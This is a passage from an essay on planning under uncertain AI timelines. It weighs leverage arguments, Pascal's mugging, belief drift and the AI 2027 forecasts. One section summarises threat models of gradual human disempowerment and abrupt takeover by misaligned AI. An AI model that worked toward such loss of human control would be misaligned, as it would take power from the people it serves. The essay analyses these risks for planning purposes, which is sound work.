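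He argues that people should start by treating themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles a small part of the galaxy and a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance is 1 in a million trillion.

Raising a claim's probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes evidence that is about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill estimates that this ratio is about 3 for a randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance, and the arguments about AI and other dangers are informal.

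MacAskill accepts that evidence can quickly overcome a prior as low as 1 in 100 million. Anyone who deals out a shuffled deck believes the order they see, though its prior probability was about 1 in 10⁶⁸. But if the cards come out in perfect order, it is far more likely that nobody shuffled them. He thinks the claim that "we live at the most important time ever" is like the perfectly ordered deck, because bad reasoning could so easily explain it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person reasons poorly about such questions, and a 1% chance that poor reasoning would lead to this particular conclusion. The chance of reaching the belief by mistake is then 1 in 1,000, against a 1 in 100 million chance that it is correct. Such a mistake could arise because people notice what is happening around them more than what might happen later, and because those who want more action on extinction have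 a motive to exaggerate.

If he is right, many people who want to improve the distant future should invest their money for later generations. At a real return of 5% a year, it would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's prior assumes the long future will happen, while people who think this time is critical usually think so because they believe it might not. The correct prior has to average over both possibilities. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least a tenth of 1 in 7,700, or 1 in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. The required evidence falls from a factor of 10 million, using MacAskill's smaller population, to a factor of about 8,500.

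A skeptic may reject the 10%, which is itself a claim about how dangerous the present is. But even at 0.01%, the prior would be 1 in 77 million, more than ten billion times MacAskill's lower figure. The astronomical part of the improbability comes almost entirely from assuming that humanity survives.

The strongest reply is that a person has a lot of specific evidence, much of it hard to attribute to bias. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky argues that there are many reasons to think this century is special before looking at the details of AI. MacAskill himself lists some of them, including that humans live early in their history, on a single planet, and during unusually fast economic and technological growth. He thinks these facts would support any time in the next few centuries as much as the present. But if they narrow the range to the next 300 years, a 30-year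 career covers about a tenth of that period, and evidence about AI has to make up only the remaining factor of ten.

MacAskill's skepticism also leaves room for a leverage argument. In an earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he thought that even a 0.1% credence that we are might justify spending significant resources now. The relevant comparison for that decision is with people who could inherit the resources, so the influence of people a million years from now doesn't matter if the money can't reach them.

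### Is work on AI risk Pascalian?

People who call AI safety a Pascal's mugging often confuse the chance that a catastrophe will happen with the chance that one person's work will prevent it.

Most specialists' estimates of the risk from AI are not tiny. The median in the 2026 summit survey was 25%, and Carlsmith's estimate rose above 10%. Both figures come from people who chose to study the danger, so they may be too high. If they were ten times too high, the risk would still be at least 1%, a level at which governments and insurers routinely act.

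The second probability can be very small. In the earlier example of a field of 1,000 researchers, one more researcher cut the probability of catastrophe by about 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 35,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that researcher saves about 230,000 lives in expectation, without counting anyone born later. A person who instead gave away $2 million over a career would save 1,000 lives at Wilkinson's illustrative price of $2,000 a life. The research career is the better choice unless its estimate is more than about 230 times too high. The estimate could easily be that far off, but this is an ordinary argument about an uncertain estimate, and nobody can settle it by making the stakes bigger, as the mugger does.

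The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* compares the case for improbable, high-stakes causes with the case for voting. Suppose an election has 10 million voters, and one candidate's total is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4.5 and 5.5 million. The chance that a single vote decides the result is about one in a million. If the better candidate would make each of the country's 20 million people $100 better off, the vote's expected value to the country is $2,000. In a country ten times as large, the chance is ten times smaller and the benefit ten times larger, so the expected value is still $2,000. This proportional fall in the chance is a leverage penalty, and few people consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging.

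The comparison with voting supports acting on small probabilities, but it makes the case for AI safety look stronger than it is in two respects. Polls and past elections help check estimates of the chance that a vote matters, and nothing comparable exists for a safety researcher. A vote also moves the result in only one direction, whereas safety work can backfire. If a researcher has a 1 in 35,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing one, for example by speeding up dangerous research, the net reduction in risk is only 1 in 280,000. If the chance of causing one is 1 in 30,000, the researcher does harm on average.

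Discounting small probabilities would not clearly rule out AI safety work. If people ignore every chance below 1 in 1,000, none of the 1,000 researchers should do the work, although together they cut the risk by 10 percentage points. Under the same rule, nobody should vote. Applying the threshold to the whole field's effect avoids this problem and preserves the case for the work. Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* reaches a similar conclusion. According to a *Summary* of the paper, discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging without defeating the case for trying to improve the far future.

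In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (2018), Daniel Kokotajlo observed that it is hard to find a principle that undermines mainstream work on the distant future without also undermining seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. The chance that a seatbelt saves a life on any one drive, for example, is well below one in a million. But he also thought that, while philosophers disagree so much, it was naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

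Leverage arguments differ in how much they depend on tiny probabilities. The three below begin with one from the first section.

| Argument | Credence in the scenario | What it has to beat | Tiny probability it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for transformative AI in two years instead of fifteen | 25% | Other safety work | None |
| Work on AI safety instead of giving to malaria charities | 10% or more | A nearly certain good | The chance that one person's work matters |
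| Plan for a one-in-a-billion scenario because its stakes are vast | 1 in a billion | Everything else | The credence itself |

A researcher choosing between preparing for a two-year timeline and a fifteen-year one is very unlikely to be decisive either way. If the researcher's effect were a thousand times smaller than the table in the first section assumed, testing safeguards would score 0.00475 and founding a field 0.003, so testing would still be the better choice. Most disputes about timelines and research agendas are also between options where one person is very unlikely to be decisive.

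The choice between AI safety and malaria charities rests on a small personal probability, and a person who dislikes long shots may reasonably choose the malaria charities. Planning for a one-in-a-billion scenario is much closer to Pascal's mistake. Nobody can distinguish a credence of one in a billion from one in a trillion by introspection, so the result depends almost entirely on how large someone says the stakes are.

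Balfour (2021) shows in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* that a mugging of this kind doesn't need magic. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint, relying on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday act could affect it. Suppose that chance is 1 in 10²⁰ and the future could hold 10³⁰ lives. Buying the pint is then worth ten billion lives in expectation. A person who accepts this calculation still has no reason to buy the drink, because the same money would have a better chance of affecting the future if given to almost any serious project. But they would be choosing the project by the stranger's reasoning, using a probability they had no way of estimating.

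## What is lost by neglecting likely scenarios

Giving almost all of a plan's weight to an improbable scenario can be a mistake even when none of the probabilities are tiny, because it leaves almost none for the probable scenarios. Lower leverage is a reason to give a likely scenario less weight, but not to drop it altogether.

Suppose someone thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late, and that work does four times as much good if it arrives early. The decision weights are 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for the early scenario and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for the late one, so the late scenario keeps 37% of the total weight. This person may still be right to spend all their time on the early scenario. They are neglecting the late scenario only if nothing about it could change their choice, not even an excellent project aimed at it or the damage their own plan might do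 if AI arrives late.

### Small gains across a large probability

Testing safeguards on current models scored 16 if transformative AI was two years away (25% likely) and 1 if it was fifteen years away (75% likely), for an expected total of 4.75. If the researcher spends part of the year making the tests easy to adapt to very different models, the two-year score falls to 15 but the fifteen-year score rises to 4, so the expected total becomes 3.75 + 3 = 6.75. A researcher who considers only the two-year scenario would choose the original tests, because 16 is more than 15, and give up about 30% of the available value.

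The fifteen-year scenario is three times as likely as the other, so the 3 extra points there are worth 9 points in the other. Making the tests adaptable would therefore be worthwhile even if it lowered the other scenario's score from 16 to 8. Gains like this are easy to overlook because 3 points look small beside 16.

### Leverage for the wrong person

People can also estimate leverage correctly for one kind of worker and then wrongly apply the estimate to everybody. Ord raised this problem in July in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. When Wiblin read out Greenblatt's case for focusing on short timelines, Ord agreed with nearly all of it and admitted that he had concentrated too much on the risk of finishing a project too late. But he thought Greenblatt's reasons "don't apply to everyone."

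One benefit of planning for the near future is that people tend to think more concretely. This matters to a safety theorist who might otherwise drift into unproductive theory, but much less to someone who joins a government hoping to work up to a senior post on AI policy. Ord supposes that this person has a 50% chance of getting there by 2035. His timelines imply about a 60% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then, so the chance of holding the post in time is about 30%. If the early years of the career did no good, the post would have to do more than 3.3 times as much good as the person's best immediate option for this path to be the better choice. On Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, the figure would be about 7.

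Ord was frustrated by people saying that everyone should do only work that could pay off within about a year. Wiblin hadn't heard anyone go that far, and Ord acknowledged that those who do may only want to shift the balance a little. The advice would still be bad for someone in another profession who needs a year of study before starting in AI policy.

Wiblin knows of no organization whose mission is to work out what society should do when there is no work left for humans. Building one would take years, and Wiblin doesn't think Greenblatt should leave valuable research to do it, but someone without Greenblatt's options might be right to try.

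### Projects that cannot start late

On Ord's AI timelines, a book that needs about five years to have an effect still keeps about 80% of its expected value. Printing alone takes a publisher about a year. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared that AI might arrive first. He now considers it one of the best things he has done.

In Forethought, Ord guessed that if a person's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would remain their best option about half the time once they took AI timelines into account. He reasoned that options differ greatly in value. If a slow project would do ten times as much good as a quick one, losing 20% of its value hardly matters. Wiblin suggested that even a 50% loss would be small compared with the differences between projects, and Ord agreed.

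Both figures cover only the risk of finishing too late. Quick work may also have more leverage if AI arrives early, as Greenblatt argues and Ord accepts. The table shows how much better than quick work a slow project has to be to be worth choosing, both if quick work is equally valuable whenever AI arrives and if it does three times as much good when AI arrives early. In both cases, the slow project does no good if AI arrives before it is finished.

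| Chance that AI arrives first | Needed if quick work has no extra leverage | Needed if early arrival triples it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times as good | 1.75 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 13 times |

Even with the tripled leverage, a project with a tenfold payoff remains the better choice until the chance that AI arrives first exceeds 75%. Ord's argument therefore works well under his own timelines and many shorter ones. It probably fails for most five-year projects under the November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

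The tenfold figure may also be too high, because both of Ord's examples are successes. One is Giving What We Can, the organization he founded with MacAskill, which had dozens of people working on its projects within about five years and has gained more than 10,000 members in 17. The other is AI governance, which grew from one colleague's idea into an academic field in a decade. If half of such attempts produce nothing, the average is fivefold rather than tenfold, and the threshold falls from 75% to 57%.

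Waiting to see whether AI arrives early makes longer projects less likely to finish in time. On Ord's timelines, a five-year project has about an 80% chance of finishing in time if it starts now and about 60% if it starts five years from now, so postponing it loses about a quarter of its expected value. Ord compares the problem to that of a town beside a volcano that might erupt next year or in ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts next year, but if it prepares only for that, it wastes years in which it could have built earthworks to divert the lava.

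He suspects that people avoid slow projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if transformative AI arrived while their book was being printed. That feeling would be just as strong whether the chance of that was 20% or 80%, so it is a poor guide to which projects to start.

### Harm in the likelier scenario

The losses so far come from good that nobody does. A plan for an unlikely scenario can also make the likely one worse. Suppose a plan gains 10 if AI arrives early, which has a 30% chance, and loses 5 if AI arrives late, which has a 70% chance. Its expected value is

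0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5

Suppose a plan has a gain of 10 if the early scenario occurs and a loss of 5 otherwise, and the early scenario has a 30% chance. A leverage argument based only on the early scenario supports the plan, because 10 may be the largest gain available. But the plan loses 0.5 on average, and it would be worth carrying out only if the early scenario had more than a one-third chance or the loss were below about 4.3.

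Ordinary leverage estimates can miss the harm a plan would do in low-leverage scenarios. People call a scenario low-leverage when even their best options would do little good there, but a bad plan might still do a lot of harm. Perhaps nobody in 2026 knows how to make AI in 2040 much safer, but people in 2026 could easily damage the reputation of those who will be working on AI safety then.

Ord's main policy example is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. By 2035, the restrictions would have given China an extra incentive to build its own chip industry for 13 years, and China might have moved ahead. He recalls that the White House considered this possibility while drafting the rules but was focused on shorter timelines. He doesn't estimate how much the controls would help if AI arrives early, so the example can't show that they were a mistake.

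He also worries about people who give up their principles to please whichever companies or politicians are in charge now. If AI arrives in the late 2030s, those politicians will be out of office and governments may have taken over from the companies. *AI 2027* was intended as an illustration, but many media outlets reported it as a firm prediction, so an uneventful 2027 could discredit people who never made the forecast.

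Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to do little damage if AI takes longer, though he thinks people should still consider the possibility. This seems right for technical research, since building a monitoring tool that nobody needs in 2035 wastes some money but hurts no one. It is less convincing for laws, alliances and public campaigns, which change how other people behave and are hard to undo.

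### Late arrival

Ord, whose median date for transformative AI is 2038, suspects that the field undervalues scenarios in which it arrives late, though nobody has measured how the field divides its effort.

Ord's argument starts from AI's recent progress in mathematics and programming. In these fields a computer can often check the answer, so companies can have a model attempt a problem many times and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Most work can't be checked this way. It eventually becomes clear whether a café manager did well, but an AI that learned by this method might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. Ord thinks AI research may also need the kind of original idea that the whole field produces about once a decade.

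AI could also arrive late because people decide to delay it. Ord complains that many forecasters estimate when companies could build transformative AI if nothing got in the way, and so leave out the possibility of a moratorium. If campaigners for a pause succeed, AI will arrive late, and the outcome will depend on what people have prepared. Ord's example of such preparation is the work of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who is trying to develop a fundamentally different kind of AI with stronger guarantees of safety. This work might look irrelevant if AI began improving itself next year, but a government would find a pause easier to accept if somebody could show it a credible route to safe AI at the end.

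The evidence since March has mostly counted against late arrival. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take people years or even decades. Later, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes recording a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion swung back before it came out.

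Much of this evidence concerns tasks that are easy to check, where Ord's argument also predicts fast progress. Greenblatt's forecast covers only software tasks that are easy to check and need little new thinking. The main question is how much of AI research consists of such tasks. If most of it does, AI could speed up its own development even if it never learned to do jobs such as running a café.

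Even people who expect AI soon usually leave some room for delay. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt gave a median of around 2033 for AI that beats all humans on the job, which leaves a 50% chance that it arrives later. Last summer, Kokotajlo still gave a 10% chance of arrival after 2040. Ord considers late arrival likely and Kokotajlo considers it unlikely, so they should give it very different shares of their effort.

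### Gradual loss of human influence

The second scenario needs no sudden jump in AI's abilities and no rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without human participation. In the US, workers' pay equals about 60% of national output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and staffs the army, institutions can lose these reasons to serve people even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

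Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, the problem would move to the state. Citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them, as can happen in countries that live on oil revenue. They add that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. They base their claim that the field neglects this scenario on their observation that deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most work on existential risk from AI.

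*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, offers the most detailed criticism. People would still own the companies and data centers, so they would receive the income from AI, and they could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. Ownership would probably be very unequal, and the notes accept that most people could lose their influence this way. But it is hard to see how the leaders of the top companies and governments would lose theirs too, if they had trustworthy AI advisers to warn them. The notes include a guess that everyone being disempowered, with technical alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

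Defenders answer that much depends on what "solved" means. An AI that follows its developer's wishes wouldn't prevent the drift, but one that served humanity's considered interests might. This narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it. The claim that every human would lose power has weak support so far. The claim that most would is much better supported, and even the critics find it convincing.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out people's resistance, since each loss of influence leads to the next and nobody organizes effectively against the process. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, possibly before advanced AI arrives, and so doubts that events would follow the gradual path. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with AI surveillance could predict unrest and stop it. That answer is stronger for the end of the process than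 for the beginning, when the state would still need human police and taxpayers.

The critical notes also make a leverage argument against working on the problem now. A takeover might leave no time to respond, but people could watch a gradual loss of influence, learn more about it and use more capable AI to correct it. This would be a good reason to wait if people kept the power to act on what they learned. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that power as the process goes on, and admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

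The process may also begin earlier than the critics assume. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams outcompete other workers, and their work reflects values people wouldn't have chosen without AI, important parts of the economy could drift away from human values while people still work in them.

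### Slow diffusion

AI might become very capable and still change society slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, since people have to turn new methods into useful products and then reorganize their work around them.

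On this view, society should mainly get better at absorbing accidents and misuse. Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies could make society more fragile and power more concentrated, even though it may look sensible to someone who expects superintelligence soon.

Ord gave a related reason for delay in the July interview. He compares a superintelligence emerging from a data center to a brilliant new graduate, who lacks the experience, relationships and trust that a chief executive needs. He guesses that it would take the system between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

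The main weakness of the slow-diffusion argument is that AI companies can use their own systems immediately. Dangerous progress in AI research could happen inside one company before hospitals had adopted the same technology. Some professions also change quickly. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and had reversed that view two months later. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to push companies into handing over decisions sooner than they would like. Slow diffusion is more plausible as a forecast about the wider economy than as a reason to expect AI to stay under control.

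### Which work transfers

Greenblatt's reply applies to all three scenarios, because neglecting them loses little if work for short timelines is still useful in them. How well that work transfers depends on how quickly it goes out of date and how late AI arrives. Work that loses 10% of its remaining value each year keeps 81% if AI arrives two years later than planned and 35% if it arrives ten years later. Work that loses 30% a year keeps 49% and 3%. Greenblatt and Ord could agree about how fast work goes out of date and still disagree about whether it transfers, because Greenblatt's later scenarios mostly come sooner than Ord's.

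A useful test is to ask what the finished work would accomplish ten years after the expected date if that date passed without incident.

| Work aimed at an early arrival | Ten years later |
|---|---|
| Training people to test and monitor AI | Mostly useful, since they can learn new methods |
| Emergency plans for governments | Useful after revision |
| Tools built around this year's models | Little use if the technology has changed |
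| Close ties with today's leading companies | Little use if governments run the main projects |
| Warnings that name a date | Possibly harmful |

Greenblatt's claim therefore holds best for work that trains people or produces general methods, as much technical research does, and least well for work that depends on who is in power or how today's models work.

Work for long timelines can also help early. A doctoral student can publish useful results and organize other students long before graduating, and a civil servant may influence a decision while still junior. Greenblatt thinks work for long timelines tends to transfer less well to short timelines than the reverse. That is probably right for a book or a new mathematical theory, which may have no effect until it is finished.

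How much is lost by neglecting gradual disempowerment depends on how far alignment work would help prevent it. If the critics of Kulveit and colleagues are right, work that makes AI systems trustworthy would help a great deal, because those systems could warn people and help them coordinate. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it would help much less, because institutions can drift away from human interests while each system follows its instructions. They want researchers to measure how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much of the economy it accounts for. That work has to begin while people still make most of the decisions, because nobody can collect the missing figures later.

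## How acting as if a scenario were true changes what people believe

Someone can correctly calculate that they should prioritize the early scenario, keep planning for the late one too, and still go wrong because years of planning for early AI have convinced them that it is coming. This is belief drift, a gradual rise in credence in a scenario that comes from planning for it rather than from evidence. It undermines the plan that caused it, because an inflated credence makes the scenario's decision weight too high.

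### Believing and accepting

Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it for some purpose. In *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), Michael Bratman imagines someone planning a construction project who has a range of cost estimates for each part. To decide whether to do the whole project at once, the planner assumes each part will cost the top of its range. The planner doesn't believe the project will cost that much, and would reason differently if offered a bet on the actual total.

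On Bratman's account, belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, and people can't adopt it at will. Acceptance can depend on how bad a mistake would be, and a person can accept a claim for one decision but not for another. L. Jonathan Cohen draws a similar distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), where belief is a disposition to feel that something is true and acceptance is a policy of using it as a premise. Throughout a trial, a defense lawyer can accept that a client is innocent while feeling fairly sure the client is guilty.

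An act-as-if assumption is an acceptance in this sense. A researcher who gives the two-year scenario a 25% probability can use it as a premise for choosing experiments and still say 25% when a friend asks. This does no harm as long as the researcher keeps the premise separate from the belief. But the lawyer's trial ends and the builder soon gets a bill, whereas someone planning for early AI may use the same premise in every working decision for years before finding out whether it was right.

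Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God but couldn't to act as if they believed, by taking holy water and having masses said, because he expected belief to follow. AI researchers have good reason to avoid this process, which Yudkowsky warns about when he complains that the inventors of desperate schemes have left reality.

### How a plan becomes a belief

One way that acting as if a scenario were true changes people's beliefs is by changing what they read. A researcher preparing for AI in two years reads every new benchmark result, because it could change this month's work. The same researcher skips a report on how slowly hospitals adopt software, because it wouldn't change anything they do. Suppose that ten signs of early arrival and ten signs of late arrival appear in a year, and each shifts the odds by a factor of 1.2. They cancel out for someone who reads all twenty.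 Someone who reads all ten early signs and only five of the late ones ends the year with odds of early arrival about 2.5 times as high, which raises a credence of 25% to about 45%, even if they weigh each sign correctly.

Other people can also mistake a plan for a forecast. In his Forethought essay, Ord notices that people who worry about AI talk a lot about the next few years because AI arriving then would matter so much. More cautious commentators talk about the next 10 to 20 years because they think AI is more likely to arrive then. Both groups are right on Ord's own distribution. But a listener who goes by how often people mention each date will conclude that the field expects transformative AI very soon.

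That conclusion can then influence the person whose planning prompted it. Suppose two colleagues each give the early scenario a 25% probability, and one begins planning for it because of its leverage. The other mistakes the plan for a forecast, treats it as the judgment of someone who is right 70% of the time, and moves to 44%. The planner hears the colleague's new opinion, treats it the same way, and also moves to 44%, though neither has learned anything about AI.

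Finally, people may come to believe what they repeatedly say, which psychologists have studied directly.

### The experiments

In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed many experiments in which people explained or imagined an outcome and then judged how likely it was. Doing so usually made them more confident in that outcome. In one experiment, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought a Carter victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Koehler concluded that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it, because they start to see the problem, and to search for and judge evidence, in terms of that hypothesis.

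In *"Saying Is Believing"* (1978), E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes had students summarize a description of a man whose behavior was partly good, partly bad and partly ambiguous. The students wrote for a listener who supposedly liked or disliked him, and they slanted their summaries to suit the listener. They later remembered the original description as closer to their own summary than it was, and their liking for the man shifted the same way. Students who expected to write a summary but never did showed no such shift, so the writing itself seems to have caused it.

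A follow-up by Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and Stephan Groll (2005) found a limit to this effect. German students slanted their summaries for both German and Turkish listeners, but their memories changed only when the listener was German. If that holds more widely, a researcher who stresses short timelines to a skeptical official is less likely to come to believe in them than one who stresses them every week to like-minded colleagues.

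The best-known experiments on acting against one's beliefs come from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on dull tasks, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant the tasks were fun. When students later rated the tasks from −5 to +5, the average was 1.35 for those paid $1, −0.05 for those paid $20, and −0.45 for those who told no lie. According to Festinger's theory, $20 was enough to justify the lie, but students paid $1 eased their discomfort by deciding the tasks had been fairly enjoyable.

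Many later experiments varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. People write an essay against their own view, and the theory predicts that they will change their minds more if they feel free to refuse. David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Attitudes did not differ significantly between people who had a lot of choice and people who had little. But people who wrote against their own view ended up closer to the view they had defended than people who wrote a neutral essay did.

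The replication therefore casts doubt on dissonance as the explanation, but not on the observation that people move toward a position after arguing for it. They may persuade themselves while thinking up arguments, or they may give the answer they think the experimenter wants. If choice makes no difference, an employee assigned to a short-timelines team could move toward believing in short timelines as much as a volunteer would.

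None of this is direct evidence about professional forecasters. The participants, mostly students, spent about an hour on a subject they had little reason to care about, and the experimenters mostly measured attitudes rather than probabilities. Professionals know more and often check one another's work, but they also plan for the same scenario for years, and their careers depend on it.

For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files with standard risk-assessment tools. They led some to think they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Those on the prosecution side tended to give higher risk scores, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. So a role can shift trained people's estimates even when they use a structured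 method. AI safety researchers' estimates are likely to drift in the same way, but by an unknown amount because, unlike courtroom experts, most of these researchers have no client to please or opponent to beat.

### Counting leverage twice

Belief drift does the most damage when someone treats a decision weight as a credence and then runs the leverage calculation again. The table illustrates this by starting with Greenblatt's shares of decision importance and repeatedly applying the multipliers from Levin's Multiplier post.

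| Times the multipliers are applied | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Once (Levin's result) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Twice | 73% | 14% | 11% | 2% |
| Three times | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0.3% |

Only the second row applies the multipliers correctly. By the third row, the period after 2036 has almost no share left, although Greenblatt gave it the largest share.

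This can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. Levin could mention to a colleague that he puts 44% on the years before 2029. The colleague assumes this is a forecast, remembers that early work has about three times the leverage, and multiplies the two. Each step would be reasonable if the 44% were a forecast.

Counting leverage twice can reverse a decision. Levin gives the example of a master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028. On his weights, the degree is worth it if it at least doubles its holder's effectiveness in each later year up to 2036. If the leverage multipliers are applied twice, the degree has to quadruple it. Someone whose effectiveness would triple should therefore enroll, but would turn the degree down if they counted leverage twice.

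Credence can also drift up to the decision weight in small steps. The researcher who gives the two-year scenario a 25% credence gives it a decision weight of 57%, because they have four times the leverage there. Suppose that each time they revise their forecast, their credence moves a tenth of the way toward their current decision weight. Each revision adds only about three points, but the credence reaches 41% after five revisions and 57%, the original decision weight, after ten. By then the decision weight has risen to about 84%, so the credence keeps climbing.

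### AI 2027

The most public example of people taking a scenario for a forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI automates its own development during 2027 and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant it as more than the illustration that Ord takes it for. They call it their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, though they also describe it as "one of many possible futures." In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they chose what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timelines, misalignment and the government's role, but then had to fill in many details they knew were individually unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI would have.

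*Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander's launch announcement on Astral Codex Ten, says that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. They kept the scenario in 2027 because it was still his most likely single year and changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of things going at least that fast.

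The most likely year for AI to arrive can be much earlier than the median, because AI can't arrive before today but could take many decades. Ord's essay describes Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, with only a 27% chance of arrival by the peak, so anyone who took "most likely in 2028" to mean "probably by 2028" would have misread it.

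A detailed story also makes an event seem more probable than a bare statement does. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second, although the second can happen only if the first does. Every detail in *AI 2027* makes the whole story less probable but probably more convincing.

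News coverage often missed these distinctions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists errors in articles published after the group revised its forecasts. The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several outlets also compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made Kokotajlo's forecast seem to slip by about three and a half years, from 2027 to December 2030. His median had slipped by about two and a half years.

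So readers did form a belief from the scenario, though only about what its authors thought. The same page lists the authors' medians over several years, which is unusually good evidence on whether their own beliefs drifted.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
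| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo spent more than a year writing about 2027, and his median moved away from it, the opposite of what we would expect from belief drift. Lifland's median moved seven years closer to the scenario while the group was writing and four years back afterward, which looks more like drift. He attributes part of the change in mid-2024 to spending time around people with shorter timelines. But he attributes later changes to things like unexpectedly high benchmark scores, a timelines model he was helping to build, and corrections to that model after publication.

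People who spend time around others with shorter timelines may shorten their own because of social pressure or because they learn what the others know, so suspecting them of drift can also be a mistake. In 2021, Lifland discounted the opinions of people with shorter timelines because he considered them a biased sample, and his median for transformative AI was 2060. Given how fast AI has progressed since, discounting those opinions seems to have made his forecast worse.

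All these medians are now out of date. In January, Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks was as late as the end of 2030. By November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

The new figures assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which is easy to forget when quoting them. Lifland and colleagues adopted this assumption in August because some of them had already been forecasting that way and others hadn't thought much about it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of reaching a milestone in 2027 on that assumption, but thinks there is a 30% chance of a deliberate slowdown that would delay it past 2027. The forecaster's overall probability of reaching it in 2027 is then 42%. A campaigner for a slowdown who quotes the 60% as an unconditional forecast is assuming that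 the campaign is certain to fail.

### The one percent doctrine

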